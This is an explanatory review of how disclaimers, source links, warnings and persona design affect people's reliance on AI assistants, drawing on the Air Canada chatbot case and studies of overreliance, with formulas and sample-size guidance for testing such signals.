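# Showing that an AI assistant can be wrong: disclaimers, source links and persona

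## What a fallibility signal is meant to do

A fallibility signal is any feature of an AI assistant's presentation meant to show users that its answers may be wrong. The most familiar example is the small notice under a chat window that the assistant can make mistakes. Airlines, banks, hospitals, employers and government departments now provide assistants to the public and their own staff, and a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one.

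Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the lower fare after travelling if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight out and later a flight back, then applied for the refund, but the airline's actual policy excluded completed trips. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct rule, but the link did not prevent the mistake.

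Air Canada's chatbot was an organisation-backed assistant. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) treats a system as organisation-backed if an organisation offers it through its own channels, or if users reasonably take it to be giving information on the organisation's behalf. The paper reviews hallucinations, which are plausible answers that are false or that depart from the source, policy or evidence they should rest on. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of system produced the bereavement answer, so it is unclear whether the answer was a hallucination in the technical sense, though this made no difference to the customer.

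### How often current assistants are wrong

The error rate of current assistants varies a great deal with the questions asked and how the answers are scored. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on how seven live services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, answered questions that Americans commonly type into Google before an election. In an October 2026 sample, 5.1% of all answers had at least one clear factual error. Answers about how to vote were worse, with 13.9% outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact and 5.9% that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these voting questions, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in ten, Copilot in one in four and Claude in one in three. A month earlier, Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for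 Election Help*, had reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude fell short, but that count included incomplete answers as well as outdated ones.

An organisation-backed assistant answers questions about rules and deadlines every day, so the voting figures are closer to its situation than results from a general knowledge quiz would be. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate. The recurring faults were old facts presented as current and rules from one UK nation presented as though they applied in all four. A reader who doesn't check the rules is unlikely to notice either fault.

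Published benchmark figures need careful reading. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a deliberately hard test of factual recall, on which the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of questions correctly. The lowest "hallucination rate" is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, but this is a percentage of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered has a hallucination rate of 25% (10 out of 40), although it gave wrong answers to only 10% of all the questions. A bank that wants to know how often its assistant misleads customers has to measure that on its own customers' questions.

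### Four kinds of signal

A general disclaimer is a notice, the same for every answer, that the assistant can make mistakes. A targeted warning appears only on the answers, passages or subjects where error is more likely. One version highlights the words in which the model has low confidence. Source links let the user open the document that an answer should rest on. The last kind of signal is the persona, the character an assistant presents through its name, picture, voice, tone and way of referring to itself. An organisation can make the persona plainly artificial in the hope that users will treat the assistant as a fallible machine rather than a knowledgeable colleague.

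All four act on the user and do not make an answer more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate them from measures that act on the system, such as human review before an answer goes out, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up passages in a trusted collection and composes its answer from them. One product can use both kinds of measure, since a retrieval system can also display links to the passages it found. The retrieval may improve the answer, but the links help only if users follow them or at least become more careful on seeing them.

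### From doubt to decision

Blanchard and colleagues describe four steps between the signal and any benefit. The user must first become skeptical and recognise that this particular answer may be wrong or need checking. They must then try to verify it by comparing it with another source. This check must expose the error. Finally, the result must change the user's reliance, meaning whether the answer affects what they decide or do.

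Readers may doubt an answer because it looks implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with something they already know. They may also double-check an answer that reads well because they know that assistants often get figures, citations, policy terms and medical guidance wrong. Knowing which kinds of content are error-prone matters more as the writing improves, because a fluent answer can be wrong without looking odd.

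In Moffatt's case, this sequence failed at the first step. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, but there was no evidence that the call covered claiming it afterwards. Moffatt apparently thought the amount was worth a call, but not the rule about when to claim it.

Other people doubt an answer but don't check it. Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 participants used an assistant to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Liu's team had inserted plausible falsehoods into the assistant's answers. Hesitating over a falsehood and then accepting it was one of the habits that distinguished the most overreliant participants. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) suggests that this happens because people under time pressure or mental load tend to trust answers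 instead of checking them.

People who check an answer can also miss the error. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that displayed wrong answers to three of them. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. This does not prove that searching is useless, because participants chose when to search and may have searched most on the questions they found hardest. But the paper also cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

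People who check an AI's answer and find evidence against it may still follow it. Klingbeil and colleagues, whose work Yazan and colleagues also describe, found that people followed AI advice over expert recommendations even when the advice contradicted clear evidence, to their own and others' detriment. A link is also of limited use for settling a doubt if the linked page contradicts the chatbot and the customer doesn't know which prevails. A customer who read both the Air Canada chatbot's answer and the linked page would have found two contradictory statements from the same airline, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal observed that the airline never explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot.

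Research has so far concentrated on reliance, the end of this sequence. Blanchard and colleagues' table of the evidence lists 18 studies. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Ten looked at reliance alone, and none covered all three. So when a study finds that a warning lowered reliance, it often cannot show whether people checked more, checked better, or simply liked the assistant less. Few of the studies involved a real organisation's assistant.

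Lower reliance is not always an improvement. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right answer that would have helped. An organisation should want appropriate reliance, in which people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If an assistant is right 90 times in 100, and a notice makes people discard ten of the 100 answers at random, they will on average lose nine right answers and avoid one wrong one. The notice reduces overreliance but does more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong answer is far more harmful than losing a right one. Tests of a design therefore have to measure the two errors separately.

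Both errors occurred in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. This difference depended mostly on attitudes they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, and only slightly on the answers themselves. A signal that is the same for everyone therefore reaches some people who need it and others who are already too wary.

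### Why people seldom question an answer

People using an organisation's assistant to change a booking or find out whether a symptom needs a doctor rarely stop to judge whether its statements are true unless asked to. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that ordinarily they do not even think of doubting. He considers this habit sensible because conversation could not work without it and most people are honest most of the time. But it also means that people are fooled when a message is false, as Levine (2021) notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*.

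On this account, a fallibility signal is meant to supply the missing trigger. How strong that trigger has to be is a separate question. In an early experiment, Levine and Steven McCornack deliberately made some participants suspicious, but even the most suspicious group still leaned towards belief.

The theory is about people presuming that other people are honest, and an assistant has no honesty to presume. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) nevertheless extends it to AI, opening with the example of students who hand in invented references. The extension is plausible for an assistant that speaks for a hospital or a ministry, because the user is then trusting the institution as much as the software. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established whether assistants backed by an organisation make people less careful than they would be with an ordinary web search.

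*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that seems to conflict with Levine's claim. Across more than 190,000 participants, people more often rejected true information than accepted false information. The two findings can be reconciled, because asking people to judge whether something is true already prompts them to doubt it, and Levine's claim is about what happens without a prompt. If that reading is right, designers face the risk that users will never think to question the assistant, and also the risk that a reminder to do so will lead them to reject good answers.

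### Why an accurate model is not enough

A large medical experiment gives reason to be cautious about expecting the problem to shrink as models improve. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them short descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to choose the right level of care, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand. Three groups each worked with a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service website.

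When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the output included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People working with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

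The transcripts show that accuracy was lost both before and after the model responded. In 16 of 30 closely read conversations, the user's first message left out information needed for a correct answer. The model mentioned a relevant condition in between 66% and 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but in roughly half of those the user left it out of the final answer. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, of which only about a third were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Two participants explained their choice by treating the assistant as humanlike, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another participant showed skepticism by deliberately withholding some symptoms, then used them to verify the model's suggestions.

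Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on their own but leave open whether users would benefit. An assistant that asked better questions could recover some of what people forget to mention. But participants who saw the right condition on the screen and left it out of their answers needed a way to tell which of two or three suggestions to believe. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't help them choose, because it applies equally to every suggestion.

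## Deciding what counts as success and testing for it

A fallibility signal succeeds if it brings people closer to appropriate reliance. Counting how often users agree with the assistant cannot show this, because many would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers therefore usually ask for the user's own answer first.

### The two-stage test

In a two-stage test, the participant answers a question alone, sees the assistant's answer, then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this kind of test. Researchers can compare the two answers to see whether the assistant changed the participant's mind, then check both against the correct answer to see whether the change helped.

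Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran such a test with 400 people, who answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Their advice came from a large language model (LLM), the type of software behind current chatbots. The researchers left out every case in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, because the participant then had nothing to decide. They sorted the remaining cases into four outcomes:

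- Positive LLM reliance (PL): the person switches to the assistant's answer and does better.
- Negative self-reliance (NS): the person keeps their own answer, although switching would have helped. This is underreliance.
- Positive self-reliance (PS): the person keeps their own answer, and switching would not have helped.
- Negative LLM reliance (NL): the person switches and does worse, or no better. This is overreliance.

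These counts give three measures. Relative LLM reliance is the share of helpful answers that people accept, and relative self-reliance is the share of unhelpful answers that they reject. The appropriate reliance ratio is the acceptance rate for helpful answers divided by the rate for unhelpful ones.

- Relative LLM reliance: RLR = PL ÷ (PL + NS)
- Relative self-reliance: RSR = PS ÷ (PS + NL)
- Appropriate reliance ratio: ARR = RLR ÷ (1 − RSR)

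A ratio of 1 means people accept helpful and unhelpful answers equally often, so they are not telling the two apart. A ratio above 1 means they accept helpful answers more often.

Numerical questions need another measure, because people can move part of the way towards the assistant's figure. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

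- Weight of advice: WoA = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who expects a repair to cost £200, reads an estimate of £300 and settles on £250 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the estimate. The researcher still has to decide how large a move counts as reliance. In the bean task, 79.7% of cases counted as reliance if any real movement was enough, but only 32.7% did if the person had to adopt the advice almost completely. A tester who sets the threshold after seeing the results can therefore pick the one that gives the finding they want.

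Definitions also differ between studies, so two published rates with the same name may measure different things. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older approach, which counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Another ten used measures like the ones above, but these also vary. If a participant and the assistant give two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, Bo and colleagues count a switch to the assistant's answer as overreliance, whereas the scheme that Raees and Papangelis tabulate leaves this case out.

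The two-stage test doesn't fully match real use, because a customer asking about a refund seldom writes down a guess first. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that having to guess first makes people think harder, so the test is likely to underestimate how often customers accept wrong answers. An organisation can use the test to learn whether users tell good answers from bad, then add a group that sees the assistant's answer straight away, as customers do.

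### When a warning pays for itself

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers that differ from what users first thought. Of these, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and users accept 80% of each. One warning makes users more cautious in general and lowers both rates to 70%. With a selective signal instead, they accept 82% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | RLR | RSR | ARR |
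|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| General caution | 630 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Selective signal | 738 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 1.37 |

The general warning stops 10 errors but loses 90 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an accepted error does more than nine times as much harm as a lost right answer. If each lost answer leads to a £5 phone call, an accepted error must cost more than £45 on average, including what it costs the customer. This comparison is unnecessary for the selective signal, because it stops 20 errors and users also accept 18 more right answers.

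When a warning lowers the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, the break-even figure is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An assistant that is right 76% of the time gives 760 right answers and 240 wrong ones in 1,000. If both rates fall by ten points, users accept 76 fewer right answers and 24 fewer wrong ones, so accepting a wrong answer must do about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one for the warning to break even. At 90% accuracy the figure rises to 9, so a warning that only makes people generally cautious becomes harder to justify as the assistant improves. Both accuracy levels come from GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, which scored 76% on its earliest benchmark and later reached 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

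An accuracy score can still give the wrong break-even figure. The Government Digital Service often marked answers inaccurate for covering only part of the question, but a partial answer may not mislead anyone. If only 4 answers in 100 would mislead a user, the break-even figure is 24.

Leaving out the answers that users already agreed with lowers the break-even figure. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of those where it disagreed with the person, because people and machines tend to agree on the easy cases. The break-even figure for those disagreements is about 1.6 instead of 3.3. Overall accuracy is the better guide for users who have no idea of the answer, and accuracy on disagreements is better for those who already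 have a view.

Berger and colleagues also use signal detection theory to separate two things a warning might change. Discrimination (d′) is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias (c) is the general tendency to accept or reject advice. If H is the share of right advice people follow and F is the share of wrong advice they follow, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A negative c means people lean towards accepting advice. In the example above, the general warning moves c from −0.84 to −0.52 and leaves d′ at zero. The selective signal raises d′ to 0.66.

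In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI accepted its right advice only 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. They were already too cautious, and a general warning would probably have made their decisions worse. Many of these tasks involved a yes-or-no judgement about a picture or a short text, so the rates may not apply to someone chatting with a bank's assistant. The rates are still a good reason to measure how much users already rely on an assistant before assuming that they trust it too much.

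The ratio alone can also make a poor design look good. If users accept 10% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the ratio is 2, but they have rejected 810 of the 900 right answers. A test report should always give both acceptance rates next to the ratio. It should also give the losses, since *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the payoff people lose by relying too much or too little overall from the payoff they lose by relying in the wrong cases. A general warning can reduce only the first kind of loss.

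### Running the test

Testers need to know which answers are wrong, and the simplest way is to insert the errors themselves. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing staff this way in a working system, much as companies send their employees fake scam emails. The tester edits the assistant's answers or instructs the model to mislead, then checks who notices. The error must be serious enough to matter without being obvious.

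Unannounced drills are realistic but can cause real harm, so Hunter and colleagues ask testers to assess the risks beforehand and to find and repair any damage afterwards. They suggest that doctors might have the power to suspend a drill, and that in some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, drills should happen only in training. The public needs more protection than staff do, because an organisation may never find the customer who acted on a planted falsehood. It is safer to recruit customers and have them work through an invented case on a copy of the service.

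The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, such as the outdated facts and misapplied national rules that Full Fact found. Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often, which yields a lot of data from each participant. But people who see an error in every second answer may become more suspicious than customers who see one in every ten. Planting one or two errors in a longer session is closer to real use but requires more participants. The session must also include correct answers, or the test cannot detect underreliance.

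Participants should be randomly assigned to a design, and all of them should see the same questions and errors. A disclaimer or a persona affects the whole conversation, so each participant should see only one version. Warnings on individual answers can appear on some answers and not others within one session. One group should see the current design, since the organisation wants to know whether the new one is better.

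Blanchard and colleagues' separation of skepticism, verification and reliance gives the tester four things to record:

| Step | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skepticism | Whether the participant thinks this answer may be wrong or needs checking | Asking may itself cause doubt, so ask after the final decision or in a separate group |
| Attempted verification | Links opened, searches made, calls to a helpline | Someone can open a page without reading it |
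| Successful verification | Whether the participant can name the planted error | The participant may have known the right answer already |
| Reliance | The final answer or action | People may reject an answer only because they distrust everything the assistant produces |

Ordinary chat logs cannot replace this testing. They record what users type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they mostly don't show what users privately believe or later decide. Someone who leaves after one answer may have believed it or may have phoned the helpline instead.

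The choice of participants also matters. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review used laypeople or crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A hospital that wants to know how nurses will treat its assistant should test nurses on questions from their own wards.

Testing in a single session is not enough, because people change as they get used to an assistant. In a four-week study of conversations about misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' expressions of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the last week. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated their chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they had. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites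 a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. Growing agreement is reasonable if the assistant is usually right. To find out whether it has become overreliance, the organisation has to plant new errors after several weeks of use and check whether users accept them more often than they did in the first session.

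At the end, the testers should tell participants which answers were false and give them the correct ones. Hunter and colleagues also recommend explaining the purpose of the drill to staff, since people who have been fooled may start rejecting good advice.

### Signs of overreliance in the logs

Planted errors reveal overreliance only in the sessions that contain them. An easier method would be to recognise it from how people use the mouse and keyboard. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in the experiment with 77 participants mentioned earlier, which they report in full in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pauses and changes of window. The researchers then used a computer to group similar stretches of behaviour, and compared the groups with the number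 of planted falsehoods left in people's work or, in the quiz, with how much worse people did with the assistant than without it.

Copying was the easiest sign of overreliance to count. In the trip-planning task, the most overreliant users copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs that they left unedited. The least overreliant did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the quiz, which asked people to rank survival equipment, overreliant users went back to the assistant for each item, while more independent users read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. Careful readers also tended to spend time reading the task before turning to the assistant, which never happened in the groups with high overreliance.

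These signs only correlate with overreliance and could have other causes. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and knew they might be paid less if they did not work with the assistant and take the experiment seriously, so they may have done some of the fast copying to finish in time. Liu and colleagues had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. For now, an employer could use heavy copying to choose which staff sessions to review, but not to conclude that a particular person trusts the assistant too much. Copying is a less useful sign of overreliance in customers, who can act on a wrong deadline without copying anything.

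### How many answers a test needs

In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, source links lowered the acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, which makes a ten-point fall a reasonable planning figure. With the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the number of wrong answers needed in each group is

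n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. For 78% and 68% this gives about 305. A fall of only five points would need almost four times as many, about 1,160.

Planted errors can supply these 305 wrong answers directly. In a live service with a 10% error rate, each group would need about 3,050 answers, and somebody would have to check all 6,100 across both groups to find the wrong ones. In the trial of GOV.UK Chat inside the government's app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. At that error rate, about 267 answers would be wrong, too few for even one group. An earlier web trial had 23,838 questions from 10,136 people, which would be enough, but the team scored only 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand.

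The calculation assumes that answers are independent, which fails when one person contributes several. Kim and colleagues showed each of 308 participants four answers with links, and participants opened links for about 26% of the answers. If every decision had been independent, about 93 people would never have opened a link and one or two would have done so all four times. Instead, 189 never opened a link and 45 did so all four times. People evidently have habits, so a tester learns little more from a person's fourth answer after seeing the first three.

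Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For the link openings, ρ is about 0.66, so four answers from one person count as roughly 1.3 independent ones. Acceptance of wrong answers may vary less from person to person. If ρ were 0.2, a test with four planted errors per participant would need 122 people in each group, giving 488 wrong answers instead of 305. Bo and colleagues did not make this correction when planning their study. They needed about 200 samples per condition and counted two answers from each of 100 people as separate samples.

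The planted errors need variety too. A test that repeats one false deadline 305 times measures only how people respond to that deadline. Kim and colleagues used 12 questions and a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between people.

Detecting a signal's harm can take far more data than detecting its benefit. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, and rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, then a 1.1-point fall in the share of right answers users accept cancels the benefit of a ten-point fall in the share of wrong answers they accept. Detecting a 1.1-point fall from an 80% acceptance rate would take roughly 21,000 right answers per group. A smaller test could easily miss it, so a result of "no significant loss" of right answers would not show that the signal is worth having. The organisation should decide beforehand how large a loss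 it would tolerate, then make the test big enough to rule out a larger one.

### Why satisfaction and stated trust are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they trust an assistant is much easier than planting errors in it, but stated trust can change without any visible change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets an assistant's claims about research papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model when they used the interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With such a small group, the study may have missed a modest change. Judged by a survey alone, the interface would still have counted as a success at making people careful.

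Trust is also too general a measure to show whether people are careful about the answers that are wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with more trust in chatbots agreed with the answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Users' ratings can rise while the quality of their decisions falls. When Kim and colleagues added an explanation to wrong answers that had no links, participants' rating of how well the answer was justified rose from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7, while the share of participants who gave the right answer fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. Blanchard and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which people found an LLM search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

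Satisfaction scores can still show whether people like a service. In the GOV.UK app trial, 73% of those surveyed found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, though the team analysed only 45 survey responses. When the Government Digital Service simulated faster answers, satisfaction rose.

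## Whether a general disclaimer changes what people do

Two research teams tested ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", in randomised trials, and neither detected a change in how much the AI's output influenced people. Another team's longer notice helped on one of two tasks. General warnings are among the easiest signals to add, but a review by Blanchard and colleagues found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

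### The ChatGPT notice in a medical school

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, the students read an explanation, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the other one, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw a prominent notice with the explanation, warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

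The odds ratio, which compares the odds of switching in the two groups and equals 1 if there is no difference, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. For a starting switching rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to rates of roughly 8% to 32%, so the trial cannot rule out that the notice halves or doubles switching. The interval is wide partly because students changed their minds in fewer than 90 of their 558 decisions. The word "fail" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than the data justify. The trial found no evidence that the notice works, but it could have missed a useful effect.

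The notice also had little room to reduce acceptance, because students who saw no warning already rejected about 85% of the advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was near a "behavioural floor", below which further caution makes little difference. If so, the result may not apply to customers who accept most of what an assistant tells them.

The researchers had also written every case to fit both diagnoses, so it was unclear whether students should have followed the AI's advice. The trial therefore measured how often they followed it, but could not measure overreliance. The notice may have made some students think harder. Of those who kept their diagnosis, 60% in the warning group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% in the other group (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

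### A longer notice on two kinds of question

The best result for a disclaimer comes from Bo and colleagues' experiment with law-school logic questions and jars of beans. Their notice came at the end of the advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the assistant might not know the full context. About 100 people saw this version, about 100 saw the advice with no notice, and the rest saw one of two other designs.

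One of these designs highlighted the model's less certain words, in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if between 37% and 61%. The other, the implicit answer, gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so participants had to work out which option the argument supported or do the last step of the bean calculation themselves.

The table shows how often people accepted advice that would have helped them and advice that would not. For the bean task, advice counts as accepted if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

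| Task and measure | No signal | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: helpful advice accepted | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: unhelpful advice accepted | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Beans: helpful advice accepted | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Beans: unhelpful advice accepted | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
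| Beans: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). Highlighting and implicit answers reduced acceptance of unhelpful advice more than the disclaimer did, but people given these designs also accepted less of the helpful advice. On the bean task, no design significantly improved the ratio, and the implicit answer removed any sign that people could tell good advice from bad.

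The evidence that the disclaimer helped is statistically weak. Bo and colleagues compared three designs with the control on three measures, once for the logic task and at three thresholds for the bean task, which makes 36 comparisons. Following their preregistered analysis plan, they did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they acknowledge that a correction could change which results are significant. If none of the designs had any effect, about two of the 36 comparisons would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. Eight passed, and the disclaimer's improvement on the logic questions was the weakest of them. Even correcting only for the three designs would have required a p-value below 0.017. The share of correct final answers on the logic questions also did not differ significantly between designs.

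The word "verify" is also a problem, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so all they could do was think again. That may be enough for a logic question, where the answer follows from the text, but a customer who wants to know an airline's refund deadline has to look it up. The task on which the disclaimer worked is therefore unlike most questions that people ask an organisation's assistant.

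In the bean task, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of helpful advice from 47% to 39% and of unhelpful advice from 32% to 21%, if only near-complete adoption of the assistant's figure counts as acceptance. The drop for helpful advice could be due to chance. But if both drops also occurred with an assistant that gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, users would accept 72 fewer right answers and 11 fewer wrong ones. The disclaimer would then do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer were more than six times as harmful as losing a right one.

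The disclaimer had advantages over the other two designs. It added little reading time, while the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the bean task. On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only design where people's confidence rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did.

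### A tutor that got the question wrong

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with similar wording. In spring 2024, students on a database course at a Canadian university used a tutor that ran on GPT-4. For a randomly chosen group, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder of its limitations and a request to check its accuracy. The 199 students who completed the assignment first answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help.

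The tutor often gave poor explanations, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers. Their confidence still rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, and the others lost 0.14. The paper concludes that disclaimers improved performance, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). The disclaimer group also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, but that difference was not significant either. Their messages to the tutor were significantly longer, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because they were explaining more of their own thinking.

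Since the tutor generally misled students on this question, anything that made them ignore it would have raised their marks. The experiment suggests that a disclaimer may reduce overreliance, but it cannot show whether students would also have rejected good advice. No student mentioned the disclaimer in their comments. Several wanted citations or links to course material, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility.

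### Lower trust without less influence

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, found that a notice about the risks of AI did not reduce trust in AI in a trial with about 5,000 people in November 2023. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) reports that participants used government web pages to answer questions about a rent increase and a health problem. Some had no chatbot, and others had one of four designs. Two designs filled the whole page, and one of these also flagged the risks of AI. In both whole-page groups, 59% of people agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 46% of those who had no chatbot.

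With more than 900 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected a difference of seven points between the two whole-page designs. The groups also differed by only one point in the share who found the information trustworthy and in the share who were confident in their answers. BIT concluded that using a chatbot changes attitudes more than being told about its risks.

A stronger warning can lower trust, but people may go on believing the false information. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had 603 Americans read either a one-sided article favouring trickle-down economics or, as a control, a harmless article about a radio host. ChatGPT had written the economics article, and most of its readers knew this. One group saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. Another read a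 174-word passage before it on how AI systems absorb human biases and make false claims. Afterwards everyone rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how far they agreed with various statements, for example that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone.

The standard notice did not significantly change readers' trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. The longer passage lowered trust in AI, but its readers agreed with the claims about as much as people who saw no warning. A Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that neither warning reduced the article's influence. This is more informative than a non-significant result, which on its own is not evidence that there was no effect.

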